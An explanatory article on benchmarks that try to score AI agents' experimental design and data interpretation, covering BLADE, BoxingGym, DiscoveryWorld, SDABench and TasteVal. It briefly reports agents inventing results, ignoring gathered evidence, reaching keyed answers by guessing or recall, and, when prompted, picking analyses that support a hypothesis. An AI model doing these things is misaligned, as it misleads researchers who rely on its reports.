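# Benchmarks that score experimental design and data interpretation by AI

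## What does it mean to score scientific judgment instead of a final answer?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a marking scheme, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Science benchmarks have multiplied as laboratories and companies began to use language models as agents, which work in steps with tools such as code, simulators and file access. Most of these benchmarks compare an agent's final answer with a key. A smaller, newer group tries to score scientific judgment, which means deciding what to measure, how to analyse it, what to distrust and how much to conclude. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) explains the difference through curve fitting. A fitted model can match the data closely and still return numbers that are not properties of the sample, so a good fit is "not evidence of a right answer". The paper describes scientific judgment as recognising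 such a situation and acting on it.

### One study, from question to conclusion

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a compound switches on a protective gene in cultured cells. Staff treat 100 samples, leave 100 untreated as controls, and measure gene activity with a sequencing machine. A sample counts as responding if the gene's activity passes a threshold.

Much of the judgment in this study comes before any data exist. Someone chose this gene rather than cell survival as the outcome, set the threshold, and chose untreated cells rather than an older drug as the comparison. These are framing decisions, which are choices made before the analysis about which question to ask, what counts as the outcome, what to compare, and when to drop a line of work. If survival was the outcome that mattered, even a flawless analysis of the gene will not reveal the mistake.

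The next step is to design the experiment. The machine takes 100 samples at a time, so the study needs two runs, and someone has to decide which samples go into each. *Experimental design for single-cell RNA sequencing* traces the standard advice to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who formalised three principles in 1935: replication, randomisation and blocking. Blocking here means spreading treated and control samples evenly over the runs, so that a difference between runs is not mistaken for an effect of the treatment. It is often the hardest of the three to follow. In this laboratory the controls were ready first, and staff loaded 90 of them into run 1 with only 10 treated samples, then put the remaining samples into run 2.

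| | Treated samples responding | Controls responding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) | +10 points |
| Run 2 | 36 of 90 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | +10 points |
| Pooled | 45 of 100 (45%) | 75 of 100 (75%) | −30 points |

An analyst who pools the runs concludes that treatment cuts response from 75% to 45%, while one who compares samples within each run finds that treatment raises response by 10 points in both runs. Response was 50 points lower in run 2 for treated samples and controls alike, perhaps because of a weak batch of reagent, and that run included 90% of the treated samples but only 10% of the controls. Multiplying this 80-percentage-point imbalance by the 50-point drop gives an apparent 40-point loss from treatment, which the 10-point gain within runs reduces to 30.

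The run is a confound, a factor linked to both the supposed cause and the outcome, which can create or hide an apparent effect. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* describes the reanalysis of a published study with a similar confound. The study compared gene activity in two ethnic groups, but most of the European samples were processed two years before the Asian samples. This gap probably explains why the study reported more than 4,000 genes as differing. Software can correct for batch effects, but *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* warns that when groups are spread unevenly across batches, the correction can make later analyses look more certain than they should.

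Whether to split data by a variable depends on how the data came about, which can't be determined from the numbers alone. *Causal inference*, a review of a textbook on the subject, retells a drug study in which the pooled and split results point in opposite directions. When the data are split by sex, the split result is correct. The review then relabels the sex column as blood pressure after treatment and keeps every number the same. Because the drug itself can lower blood pressure, splitting by it may remove part of the drug's effect.

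Weighting each run by its precision gives a rise of 10 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −7 to +27. The interval is wide enough to include zero because each within-run comparison depends on a group of only 10 samples. The faulty pooled comparison looks far more decisive, with an interval of about −43 to −17. A good analyst would report that the study found no sign of harm and weak evidence of a benefit, and that someone should repeat it with balanced runs.

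### Why a right answer is weak evidence of good analysis

In a test item based on this study, the agent receives the file and has to state whether the compound raises or lowers response. The answer key lists "raises". An agent that compares within runs earns the mark. An agent that never opens the file can also earn it, either by guessing, which works half the time, or by recalling from training that the compound activates the gene, if that is well known. An agent could also discard run 2 merely because its numbers look low, and reach "raises" from run 1 alone. But the most careful agent, which answers that the data suggest a rise but cannot establish one, may score nothing.

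In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models synthetic data on a drink's effect on health and presented the same data under two brand names. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink beneficial whenever it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful whenever it was called "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged it beneficial every time. Across the four combinations of name and true effect, each model was right exactly twice, and an answer key would have given those answers full credit even though they didn't depend on the data.

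Those models are now old, but the difficulty persists with better ones. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, ran Claude agents on 18 questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity cell by cell. The agents answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without it, so most of the score required no data analysis.

### How markers reach a score

Final-answer scoring marks only the result against a fixed key. It came first because comparing two strings takes almost no effort and two markers cannot disagree about the outcome. It is still the dominant method. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) lists automatic checking among the features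 of a good benchmark, but warns that the final result alone is not enough.

The incentive to grade against an answer key is even stronger in science, because expert labour is expensive. To address that cost, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSciBench*, have agents write the tasks. Their system revises each task, correcting ambiguities, until it is hard and has a well-defined, gradable answer. This makes marking straightforward, but it also tends to remove questions on which two competent scientists could defend different answers, where judgment matters most.

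An answer key can test judgment better when the problems are carefully designed. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes 129 problems in computational biology that use data simulated by the designers. They tuned each problem so that reasonable differences in method still give an accepted number, while plausible but wrong analyses give a rejected one. For the sequencing study, such a problem might ask for the size of the effect and accept anything from +5 to +15 points. Pooling the runs would fail, and any sensible way of weighting them would pass. Inferring good choices from an accepted number is much safer here than with a question that has two possible answers, but it depends on the designers having anticipated the wrong methods. A sound analysis with an error in the last line also gets no credit.

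Decision scoring grades the choices an agent makes on the way to a result. In the example, an agent might earn credit for noticing the uneven runs, making comparisons within each run, and stating how little can be concluded from the small groups. Ai2's *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery* describes one such scheme in DiscoveryWorld, a simulated space colony where agents investigate invented problems such as an outbreak of illness. The scheme separately scores whether agents finish the task, follow a scientific process, and understand the discovery, to distinguish insight from a lucky guess.

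*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) labels each step in agents' logs as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a change of belief and so on. In 68% of the logs, the agent gathered a result and carried on without using it. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, so the figure describes an earlier generation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the labelling. Even so, checking the final answer against a key cannot detect this kind of failure, because an agent can ignore its evidence and still get the right answer.

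To score an open answer, a marker needs a rubric, which is a list of criteria each worth points. For Simpson's paradox, Du and colleagues award full credit to a model that acknowledges the confound, identifies the relationship within the subgroups and states that the pooled figure misleads. A model that sees the discrepancy but fails to adjust for it gets partial credit, and one that relies on the pooled figure gets none. Rubrics can be very detailed. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports 19,020 criteria for 750 tasks, about 25 each. Under such a rubric, a response can earn points for good reasoning without reaching the right conclusion, or lose points for overlooking a key limitation of the assay even if its conclusion is right.

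Experts take a long time to read thousands of free-form answers, so designers often have a language model apply the rubric instead, as an "LLM judge". Du and colleagues used GPT-4o and checked it by having three doctoral students in statistics grade 150 of the same responses. The difference between the machine's score and the human score, divided by the maximum available, averaged 0.11, which they call close agreement. That difference is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but not relative to the scores of the models under test, which averaged only between 8% and 43% of the available points.

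### What counts as correct

Every one of these methods needs a ground truth, meaning whatever the benchmark treats as correct. For the sequencing study there are four candidates.

If the designers simulate the samples, they know the true effect because they wrote it into the program. GeneBench-Pro works this way, and so does SciResearch-Eval, where agents estimate the thermal properties of a simulated material. Knowing the true value also lets designers score an agent's stated uncertainty exactly. Weston and colleagues penalise an agent for a needlessly wide range, and far more heavily for a narrow range that misses the true value. The drawback is that a simulation contains only the traps its designers thought of.

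Scoring against a measured result is closer to real research. The laboratory could rerun the study with balanced runs and score the agent's prediction against the result. However, measurements are noisy and may have confounds of their own. Scoring by outcome also rewards luck, since a poorly reasoned choice of experiment sometimes turns out well.

A third standard is the decision the original team recorded, either the analysis it ran or the experiment it did next. Such records are plentiful and realistic, but the team may have been wrong, or right for budget or equipment reasons it didn't record. OpenAI's related reason for avoiding messy historical data is that two agents may choose different but equally defensible cutoffs, and the score then depends on which agent shared the benchmark author's preference.

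The remaining option is a panel of experts, who can assess things no simulation contains, such as whether a caveat matters in practice. LifeSciBench accepts a task if it has a verifiable answer or if at least 90% of the reviewers in the field agree. This threshold helps keep the scoring reliable but excludes questions on which the field is divided. Experts disagree about data analysis often enough that the BLADE benchmark takes their disagreement as its starting point.

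### Construct validity

Whichever standard the designers choose, the score might not measure judgment. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. The "construct" is the ability, which nobody can observe directly. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two main ways in which a test can fail.

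A test can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure. *How do I develop a psychological test or questionnaire?* (Giesler and Fabry, 2026) gives the example of a performance anxiety test that covers emotions but omits thoughts and bodily symptoms. The sequencing item has the same weakness. The agent receives the gene, the threshold, the control group and a tidy column labelled "run", so the framing and design are already complete, and only the analysis and perhaps the interpretation are left to score.

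A test can also reward something other than the skill it is meant to measure. Giesler and Fabry give the example of a mathematics test that depends too heavily on reading skill, which lowers the scores of poor readers. Scores can also be inflated, and Messick mentions a reading test whose passage some pupils already know. An agent that remembers what the compound does has the same advantage as those pupils.

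Validity is strictly a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, so the same score can support one conclusion and not another. The questions by Du and colleagues show how much wording matters. Each of their 15 challenges comes in five versions. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confound and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest gives no hints and asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Answering without code, o4-mini, the best of the ten models they tested, averaged 61% on the easiest versions across all the challenges and 18% on the hardest. A high score on the easiest version is evidence that a model can adjust for a confound when told to, but testing whether it would have thought to do so requires the version without hints.

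## How can an analysis be marked when experts would choose differently?

An answer key is fair only if competent analysts would all reach the answer it gives. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) tested whether analysts agree by giving 29 teams of researchers the same data and asking them all whether football referees give more red cards, which send a player off, to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, with one row for each of 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two raters had scored the players' skin tone from photographs.

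The teams reported their results as odds ratios, meaning the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, almost three times the odds. The median was 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The full range somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the two highest estimates were very imprecise and the other 27 were between 0.89 and 1.71. But if only one of these teams had done the study, there is a three in ten chance that its paper would have reported no clear effect.

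The teams' methods ranged from simple linear regression to Bayesian models. They also adjusted for 21 different sets of covariates, meaning other factors that might affect the result, such as a player's position or age. Differences in quality don't seem to explain the spread in results. The analysts rated one another's methods before seeing any results, and the median odds ratio was 1.31 for the well-rated teams and 1.28 for the rest. Teams with more statistical expertise disagreed among themselves about as much as the others did.

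One dispute was over whether to adjust for a player's league and club. A team leader noticed that the adjustment might explain why some teams had found nothing significant. Others doubted that it was defensible, because the data gave each player's club at the time of collection, while the red cards covered his whole career. The organisers asked the ten teams that had made the adjustment to rerun their models without it, then let each team decide which version to keep.

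*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020) describes a similar project with brain scans. Seventy teams received scans of 108 people making decisions about risk and tested the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams used the same sequence of steps. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority about a hypothesis, compared with the 50% that would mean an even split.

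Some of that variation came from mistakes. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams produced brain maps that showed the opposite pattern to most of the others. Four of the seven had used models that did not properly separate the brain's response to the size of a gain from its response to doing the task. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, identify three avoidable pitfalls that they think contributed to the spread of results in studies of this kind. Analysts' experience may matter more in some fields than it did in the red-card study. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports that it affected results in brain recordings made with near-infrared light. A marking scheme therefore has to accept a range of sound choices and still reject errors, and the league-and-club dispute suggests that experts won't always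 agree on which choices are errors.

### How BLADE builds a list of accepted decisions

*BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single answer key with a list of decisions that experts accept. Its 12 datasets, each with a research question, come from published papers, earlier many-analyst projects and statistics textbooks. They include the red-card dataset and others on mortgage approvals, hurricane names and how well chimpanzees crack nuts.

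They then recruited 11 analysts with an average of six years' experience. Seven were graduate students, three were data scientists and one was a quantitative researcher in finance. The experts worked on each dataset independently and recorded every decision. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, generated about 40 more alternatives per expert per dataset. The experts marked these alternatives and one another's decisions as justified or unjustified, then met to resolve unclear cases. The resulting list has 536 accepted decisions, made up of 118 conceptual variables, 246 data transformations and 172 statistical models.

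The red-card question shows how the types fit together. A referee may react to how physically imposing a player is, so an analyst might want to adjust for it. "Player physicality" is then a conceptual variable, an idea that belongs in the analysis, and it serves as a control. The dataset has no column for it, but it does have height and weight, so the analyst can calculate body mass index as the data transformation. The statistical model might be a logistic regression that predicts red cards from skin tone and body mass index.

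An agent submits all three parts, and the marking software checks whether each is on the experts' list. For the conceptual variable, GPT-4o judges whether the agent's wording, say "how physically imposing the player is", means the same as the experts'. The agent's variable must also have the same role in the analysis as the experts' variable.

Code is harder to compare, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. GPT-4o breaks the agent's code into single steps, each labelled with one of seven verbs such as "derive", "filter" or "group". The software then arranges the steps in a data-flow graph, with arrows from each column of data to the step that uses it, and from that step to the column it produces. Suppose an expert calculated body mass index in one line, while the agent first converted height from centimetres to metres and then did the division. The two graphs have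 different shapes, but the final columns contain the same numbers. The agent gets credit for that column and for every step that led to it, even if its program goes wrong later.

Another, looser test compares the steps instead of the numbers. Two steps match if they apply the same verb to the same columns and the steps before them match too. An agent that filters the data at a cutoff of 0.45 can therefore match an expert who filtered at 0.5. This addresses much of OpenAI's worry that a score might depend on choosing the same cutoff as the benchmark's author. However, the looser test does not compare formulas. By its definition, an agent that multiplied height by weight would match an expert who calculated body mass index, since both steps derive a new column from the same two columns.

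To mark a statistical model, GPT-4o writes a short description of its code, then compares that description and the model's variables with the experts' versions. Two members of the team checked 615 outputs from these GPT-4o components and found 92% to 97% correct, depending on the component.

The experts agreed with one another on 75% of transformations and 80% of conceptual variables. Agreement on GPT-4's proposals was only 27% for transformations and 13% for variables, and the experts unanimously approved fewer than a third of the proposals. These figures don't fairly measure how well GPT-4 would have chosen on its own. For conceptual variables, the prompt showed it those already listed and asked for one that differed from all of them, so the obvious good choices were already taken.

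BLADE also has 188 multiple-choice questions, which ask for the most or least justifiable option. A decision counts as justifiable if every expert approved it, and as unjustifiable if most of them rejected it. Decisions that a minority of experts rejected fall into neither group, so the questions cover only the clear cases. The best models of 2024 did well on these questions.

### What the score rewards

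The main task is to write a complete analysis, which is scored on precision and breadth. Precision (P) is the share of an agent's decisions that are on the experts' list, averaged over its runs. Breadth (B), which Gu and colleagues call coverage, is the share of the listed decisions that the agent makes at least once in ten runs. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PB/(P + B), which is low whenever either is low.

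A comparison of two imaginary agents shows the effect of including breadth. The list for the red-card question contains 16 conceptual variables. Agent A names the same four of them in every run and nothing else. Agent B names four accepted and four rejected variables in each run, but varies its selection so that ten runs together cover all 16.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 50% |
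| Breadth over ten runs | 4 of 16 (25%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Score | 40% | 67% |

Agent B wins easily, though half of its choices are bad and all of Agent A's are sound. A researcher who needed one good analysis would be better off with Agent A. But someone who wants to know how far a conclusion depends on the method has to try several, which *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* recommends for any complex dataset. Producing many acceptable analyses and picking the best one are different skills, and BLADE's main score gives no credit for the second because it counts every accepted decision equally.

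The language models of the time scored below 27% on breadth for transformations and below 13% for statistical models. (These figures match the agreement rates above only by coincidence.) The second figure is low partly because each run submits only one statistical model, and the software measures breadth out of ten when the list has ten or more. An agent that submitted the same excellent statistical model ten times would get 10%. Precision, which was below 35% for statistical models, is better evidence that the language models were weak here. Gu and colleagues read a sample of the analyses and found that the language models often stuck to a basic approach. GPT-3.5, for example, often tested a single explanatory variable with no controls.

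The highest overall score was 44.8 out of 100, from GPT-4o run as an agent that could explore the data before answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43.9 without being able to explore the data first. A literature search found no BLADE scores for models released in 2025 or 2026, so these scores show only how models performed in 2024.

### The sound choice that nobody listed

If an agent makes a good decision that none of the experts made or approved, its precision falls as much as it would for a mistake. The red-card study gives a rough idea of how often this could happen. Fifteen of the 29 teams used a set of covariates that no other team used. Good–Turing estimation, a common statistical method, uses the share of observations that have occurred only once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. By that estimate, a thirtieth team would have had about a 52% chance (15 in 29) of choosing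 a set that none of the others had chosen. A benchmark that compared whole sets with a list of the earlier ones would fail about half of new teams, however sensible their reasons.

Comparing decisions one at a time is much safer. The teams used covariates 81 times in total, and only three of those uses involved a covariate that no other team chose. The same estimate then gives a chance of about 4% that the next covariate is new. This is a good argument for BLADE's method of splitting an analysis into parts. The method helps less with statistical models, because the software compares each model together with its variables, so unusual combinations are a problem again.

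BLADE's list is fairer than one limited to the experts' own analyses, because they also reviewed each other's choices and a large number of generated alternatives. But all the alternatives came from these 11 experts and GPT-4, so a stronger model could well make a sound choice that is not on the list. Most of the experts had trained in statistics or data analysis, and none was a primatologist, which could matter for the questions about chimpanzees and monkeys.

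Some evidence from newer models suggests that fixed lists miss a lot. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) repeated the many-analyst experiment with AI agents instead of human teams. A later paper, *ForkSCOPE* (2026), reports that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from those agents' analyses did not fit the scheme prepared for classifying them. In at least one case, a decision outside the scheme changed the conclusion. The scheme was not BLADE's list, so the figure does not apply directly to BLADE, but any list written in advance could miss decisions in the same way.

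BLADE also does not score how an agent interprets its results, an omission that Gu and colleagues acknowledge. The analysts in the red-card project came closest to agreeing on interpretation. After they had discussed all the results, 78% accepted that dark-skinned players received more red cards and that the cause was unknown. For the same analysis, BLADE would give an agent that reached this conclusion the same score as one that claimed to have proved racist refereeing.

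### A return to single answers

Several benchmarks from 2026 let the agent choose its method but mark the outcome against one reference analysis. *Fisher-R1* (2026) introduces P-Bench, which gives the agent a scientific question and a dataset. The agent picks a statistical test and reports its name, the p-value, and whether to reject the hypothesis that there is no effect. The answer key comes from analyses in sources such as leading journals and well-known course notes. This is reasonable where a field has settled on a method. On the red-card question, however, either nine or twenty of the human teams would fail, depending on which analysis the designers chose as the reference.

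*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) introduces SDABench, which covers six kinds of analysis, from describing data to explaining a mechanism, and gives every question one correct answer. According to a Chinese summary of the paper, Sina's *东南大学、华东师范与港科大等追问：AI科学家真的准备好了吗？* (2026), part of the benchmark reuses material from BLADE and six other sources, but only where a program can verify the answer. This removes BLADE's distinguishing feature, which was accepting more than one defensible analysis.

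SDABench diagnoses each failure by recording the first step at which an answer went wrong. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* finds that more advanced models are better at identifying the relevant variables but still struggle to select a suitable procedure. Sina reports that wrong methods were most common in prediction tasks, with a normalised error rate of 37.7%, compared with 23.0% in tasks that draw a conclusion about a wider population from a sample. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 58% of the open questions correctly.

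*SleuthBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in more recent models. Agents use Python to find signals hidden in tables of data. Some prompts name the statistical procedure, while others describe a business concern and leave the agent to work out which analysis it calls for. Six models together answered 84% of the questions about data quality, but only 42% of those about how the variables shape an outcome. For the outcome questions, an agent has to decide which relationships to examine and which procedure fits. Claude Fable 5 scored 85.5% on data quality and 45.3% on the outcome questions, where the best of the six scored 71.9%.

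Choosing a procedure is evidently still difficult for 2026 models, even when a question has a definite answer. These benchmarks don't measure how the same models handle choices that experts would disagree on.

### Checking how the analysis was done

Another option is to check whether an agent's analysis is valid in its own right, without comparing its choices with anyone else's. Bertran and colleagues did this in their experiment with four models from 2025 and three datasets, including the red-card data. They fixed the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and left the other decisions to the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked the full record of each run for faults such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. Of the 4,946 runs, 67% passed.

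The runs that passed the audit still reached different conclusions, and on a question about television news and political views, they differed even on the direction of the effect. The researchers had also given the agents different attitudes, from doubting the hypothesis to searching for an analysis that would support it. Between these two extremes, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The audit rejected more than half of the runs by agents told to look for support, but even among the approved runs, support for the hypothesis still varied with the agents' attitudes. So a validity check can catch a bad analysis, but it has trouble catching an analyst who tries several defensible analyses and reports the most convenient one. A separate problem is whether a language model can audit reliably.

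The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, is building benchmarks that assess this kind of conduct. Its *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) describes the first, ReplicatorBench, in which agents try to replicate published findings in the social and behavioural sciences. An agent must register its plan before it analyses anything, and then follow it. Its score depends on whether it kept to the plan, how well it reasoned, how accurate its outputs were and how it handled missing information. Only some of the original findings replicate, so an agent can't do well by confirming them all.

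Registering a plan in advance makes it much harder to pick an analysis for its result, but it does not make analysts agree. Silberzahn and colleagues point out that their 29 teams would still have reached different estimates if all of them had registered plans, because the plans would have differed.

In June 2026 the Center for Open Science said it was still developing its next benchmark, which will test robustness, meaning whether a result survives when someone analyses the same data in other, equally justifiable ways. The benchmark will assess whether agents' choices of analysis are consistent, justified and transparent. Consistency should be fairly easy to check by running an agent repeatedly, and transparency by comparing its report with the record of what it tried. Neither check requires agreement on the best analysis. But an agent could make the same poor choice every time and disclose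 it fully, so the designers will still need a way to decide which choices are justified.

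## Can the choice of an experiment be scored by what it achieves?

BLADE relied on experts because a dataset offers no independent measure of how good an analysis is. A benchmark can score experiments without asking anyone to judge them, by measuring how much an experiment reduces uncertainty about a question or how far a series of experiments moves a project towards its goal. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures the reduction in uncertainty. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how quickly a series of experiments improves a result.

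### Expected information gain

Suppose the laboratory with the gene-activating compound now wants to know how the compound works. Staff have two explanations, which they consider equally likely: it acts through receptor A or through receptor B. They can block receptor A with a drug and see whether the gene stops responding. With a selective drug, the response disappears 90% of the time if the compound acts through A and 10% of the time if it acts through B. A less selective drug partly blocks both receptors, so the figures are 60% and 40%. The selective drug is obviously the better test, and expected information gain (EIG) measures how much better:

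EIG(d) = H[p(θ)] − E_y H[p(θ|y,d)]

EIG is the uncertainty before the experiment minus the average uncertainty left after it. In this example, the design d is the choice of drug and the unknown θ is the receptor. The term p(θ) is the set of probabilities that staff give to the possible values of θ before the experiment, and p(θ|y,d) is the set after they see the result y. H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. Two equally likely explanations give 1 bit of entropy, and certainty gives 0. E_y is the average over the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is.

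The probability of receptor A rises from 50% to 90% if the response disappears under the selective drug, and falls to 10% if the response persists. Either way, the remaining entropy is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or 0.47 bits, so the test yields 0.53 bits of information. The less selective drug leaves the probabilities at 60% and 40%, which is 0.97 bits of entropy, so it yields only 0.03 bits.

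The value of a test also depends on what the laboratory staff already know. If they run the selective test, see the response disappear and then repeat the test independently, the second run is worth only 0.21 bits, because A is already very probable. In a series of experiments, the probabilities after each experiment become the starting point for the next.

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) traces this way of choosing experiments to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. EIG is attractive for a benchmark mainly because it depends on the results an experiment could give, not on the one it happens to give, so a lucky or misleading result doesn't change the experiment's score.

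### How BoxingGym uses it

Calculating EIG requires the probability of every result under every value of θ. Gandhi and colleagues have these probabilities because they wrote each of their ten environments as a probabilistic model. In one, an agent measures signal strength at points it chooses to work out where the sources are. In another, it measures dugongs of different ages to learn how they grow. In a third, it offers people a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later. The agent describes each experiment in ordinary language and receives a simulated result.

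Even with a known model, the average in the formula can rarely be calculated exactly, so the software estimates it. It draws a value of θ at random, simulates a result, and divides the probability of that result under the drawn value by its average probability under many other values. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over many simulated results, approaches the EIG. For the selective drug, the expected result is 1.8 times as likely under the true explanation as it is on average (0.9 ÷ 0.5), and the unexpected one is 0.2 times as likely. The EIG is then 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, which is again 0.53 bits.

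An agent's design score is its regret, which is how far the EIG of its experiments falls short of the highest EIG among 100 random experiments. If those 100 included the selective drug and the agent chose the other one, its regret would be 0.50 bits. An agent with zero regret may still have missed the best possible experiment, because the random set may not include it.

Gandhi and colleagues gave six models, of which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the strongest, up to ten experiments each per environment. GPT-4o had the lowest regret and predicted new results well in several environments. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, had higher regret but still predicted well in some environments, so scoring only its predictions would have hidden its weakness in choosing experiments.

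After ten experiments, the models often predicted better when the prompt disguised the scientific setting than when it explained it. One disguised prompt, for example, described a choice between rewards as a set of three values. In some cases, a model had made a strong assumption, such as that a signal faded symmetrically around the centre of the grid, and did not revise it as results came in. In the rewards environment, GPT-4o's errors grew as it ran more experiments.

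BoxingGym also tests whether an agent can pass on what it has learned. The agent writes a short explanation of its findings, and a second model, which has run no experiments, uses the explanation to make predictions. The second model's predictions were worse than the agent's own, and the gap varied widely between environments. Murphy later tried this test and dropped it because the results were too variable.

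Newer models do better on at least some of the environments. Murphy ran seven of the ten with Claude Opus 4.7, with reasoning switched off. In the rewards environment, where GPT-4o had got worse with practice, both model-building agents he compared predicted almost perfectly. However, he reported only prediction errors, so his results don't show whether Opus 4.7 chooses more informative experiments than GPT-4o did.

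### When the true explanation is not on the list

Suppose the compound enters the cell directly and needs neither receptor. Staff could find this out by removing both receptors. But both of their explanations predict that the response will then disappear, so they would calculate an EIG of zero, the lowest possible score, for the one experiment that would prove both explanations wrong.

BoxingGym avoids part of this problem because its designers know the true model and use it to calculate the scores. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that EIG assumes a correct model of the results, and that this assumption generally fails outside a simulation. Even within the simulation, the score doesn't cover everything the agent needs to learn. The agent may not yet know what kind of curve describes the growth of dugongs, and may sensibly use an experiment to check, but its score depends only on how much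 that experiment reveals about the numbers in the true curve.

A fuller method would have to include what Murphy's system does. The system keeps a pool of candidate models, weights them by how well they explain the data, and picks the experiment for which their predictions differ most, as an approximation to expected information gain (EIG). It then compares the predictions with the results, and if the errors are too large, a language model proposes new candidates. In one simulated chemistry problem, the system expanded its pool twice because the models fit poorly. The second expansion added a new rate law, and the prediction error fell sharply once the system adopted it.

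In that run, much of the progress came from adding the right hypothesis. Information gain calculated over the original list of hypotheses could not have measured that step. A benchmark could credit it afterwards by checking whether predictions improved, but the score would again depend partly on luck.

The formula also leaves out cost. Gandhi and colleagues list this as a limitation of BoxingGym, and another is that agents choose settings for a ready-made experiment and never have to invent one. Cost can reverse a decision about which drug to use. The less selective drug yields about one eighteenth of the information, so judged only on information per pound, it would be the better choice if it cost less than one eighteenth as much.

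### Checklists and hidden rules

*DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024), which simulates a space colony, took a simpler approach. It lists useful actions for each task, and the software awards points as an agent performs them. In one task, the agent has to tune reactors by finding out which property of a crystal determines its resonance frequency. It earns points for picking up each crystal, trying each instrument on at least one crystal, and examining every crystal with the instrument that measures the relevant property. It earns more points for setting the right frequencies and starting the reactors.

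The checklist rewards thoroughness more than judgment. An agent that tries everything collects most of the points, while one that works out early which instrument matters loses points for ignoring the others. On the normal and hardest tasks, the most successful GPT-4o agent earned 63% of the process points but completed only 18% of the tasks and found about 12% of the required explanations. Human scientists were only somewhat ahead on process points, with 79%, but they completed 66% of the tasks and found 55% of the explanations. Across five versions of one chemistry task, the agent earned 82% of the process points without solving any of them.

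The scientists sometimes took shortcuts too. Some who got stuck on the reactor task tried one frequency after another, which can start a reactor without revealing the rule. Ai2 reported in April 2026 that some of the best systems completed about 20% of the harder tasks, but those models were already about a year old.

A benchmark from ARIA, a British research funding agency, scores an agent only on what it discovers. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five virtual worlds, each with about five invented laws that an agent has to find by experiment. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. The score counts the laws found in the best of three runs and does not penalise false ones, whereas SciResearch-Eval penalises overconfident estimates.

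In a companion task from ARIA, the agent mixes 40 ingredients to make the best possible material, and each experiment after the first 15 reduces its score. When the agents could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 made better materials on average than GPT-5.4, but it used about 159 experiments per run and GPT-5.4 used about 35. Which of them chose its experiments better depends on how much each extra experiment is penalized, and the task's designers simply set that penalty.

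### How TasteVal measures efficiency

Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, compare agents with human experts who have the same budget, so they don't have to set a price. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark, TasteVal, gives the agents and experts the problem and measures the other two abilities together.

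Its eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions don't end up in training data, but they published one unused task. In it, a researcher selects 500 million tokens (short pieces of text) from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The pool mixes news articles and encyclopedia entries with spam, menus and cookie notices, and it has over 100 times as much Chinese as Zulu. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts unseen text, with every language counting equally. A sensible early experiment might give each language an equal share with no filtering, as a baseline for later ideas.

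TasteVal divides the work between two roles to separate judgment from programming skill. The model under test is the Researcher, which describes experiments and reads the results but can't write or run experiment code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, implements each experiment and reports what happened. It must not fill in missing research decisions, suggest next steps or explain the results. Another model checks every description and sends back any that are too vague or that dictate low-level code. A similar check removes any advice from the Coder's reports.

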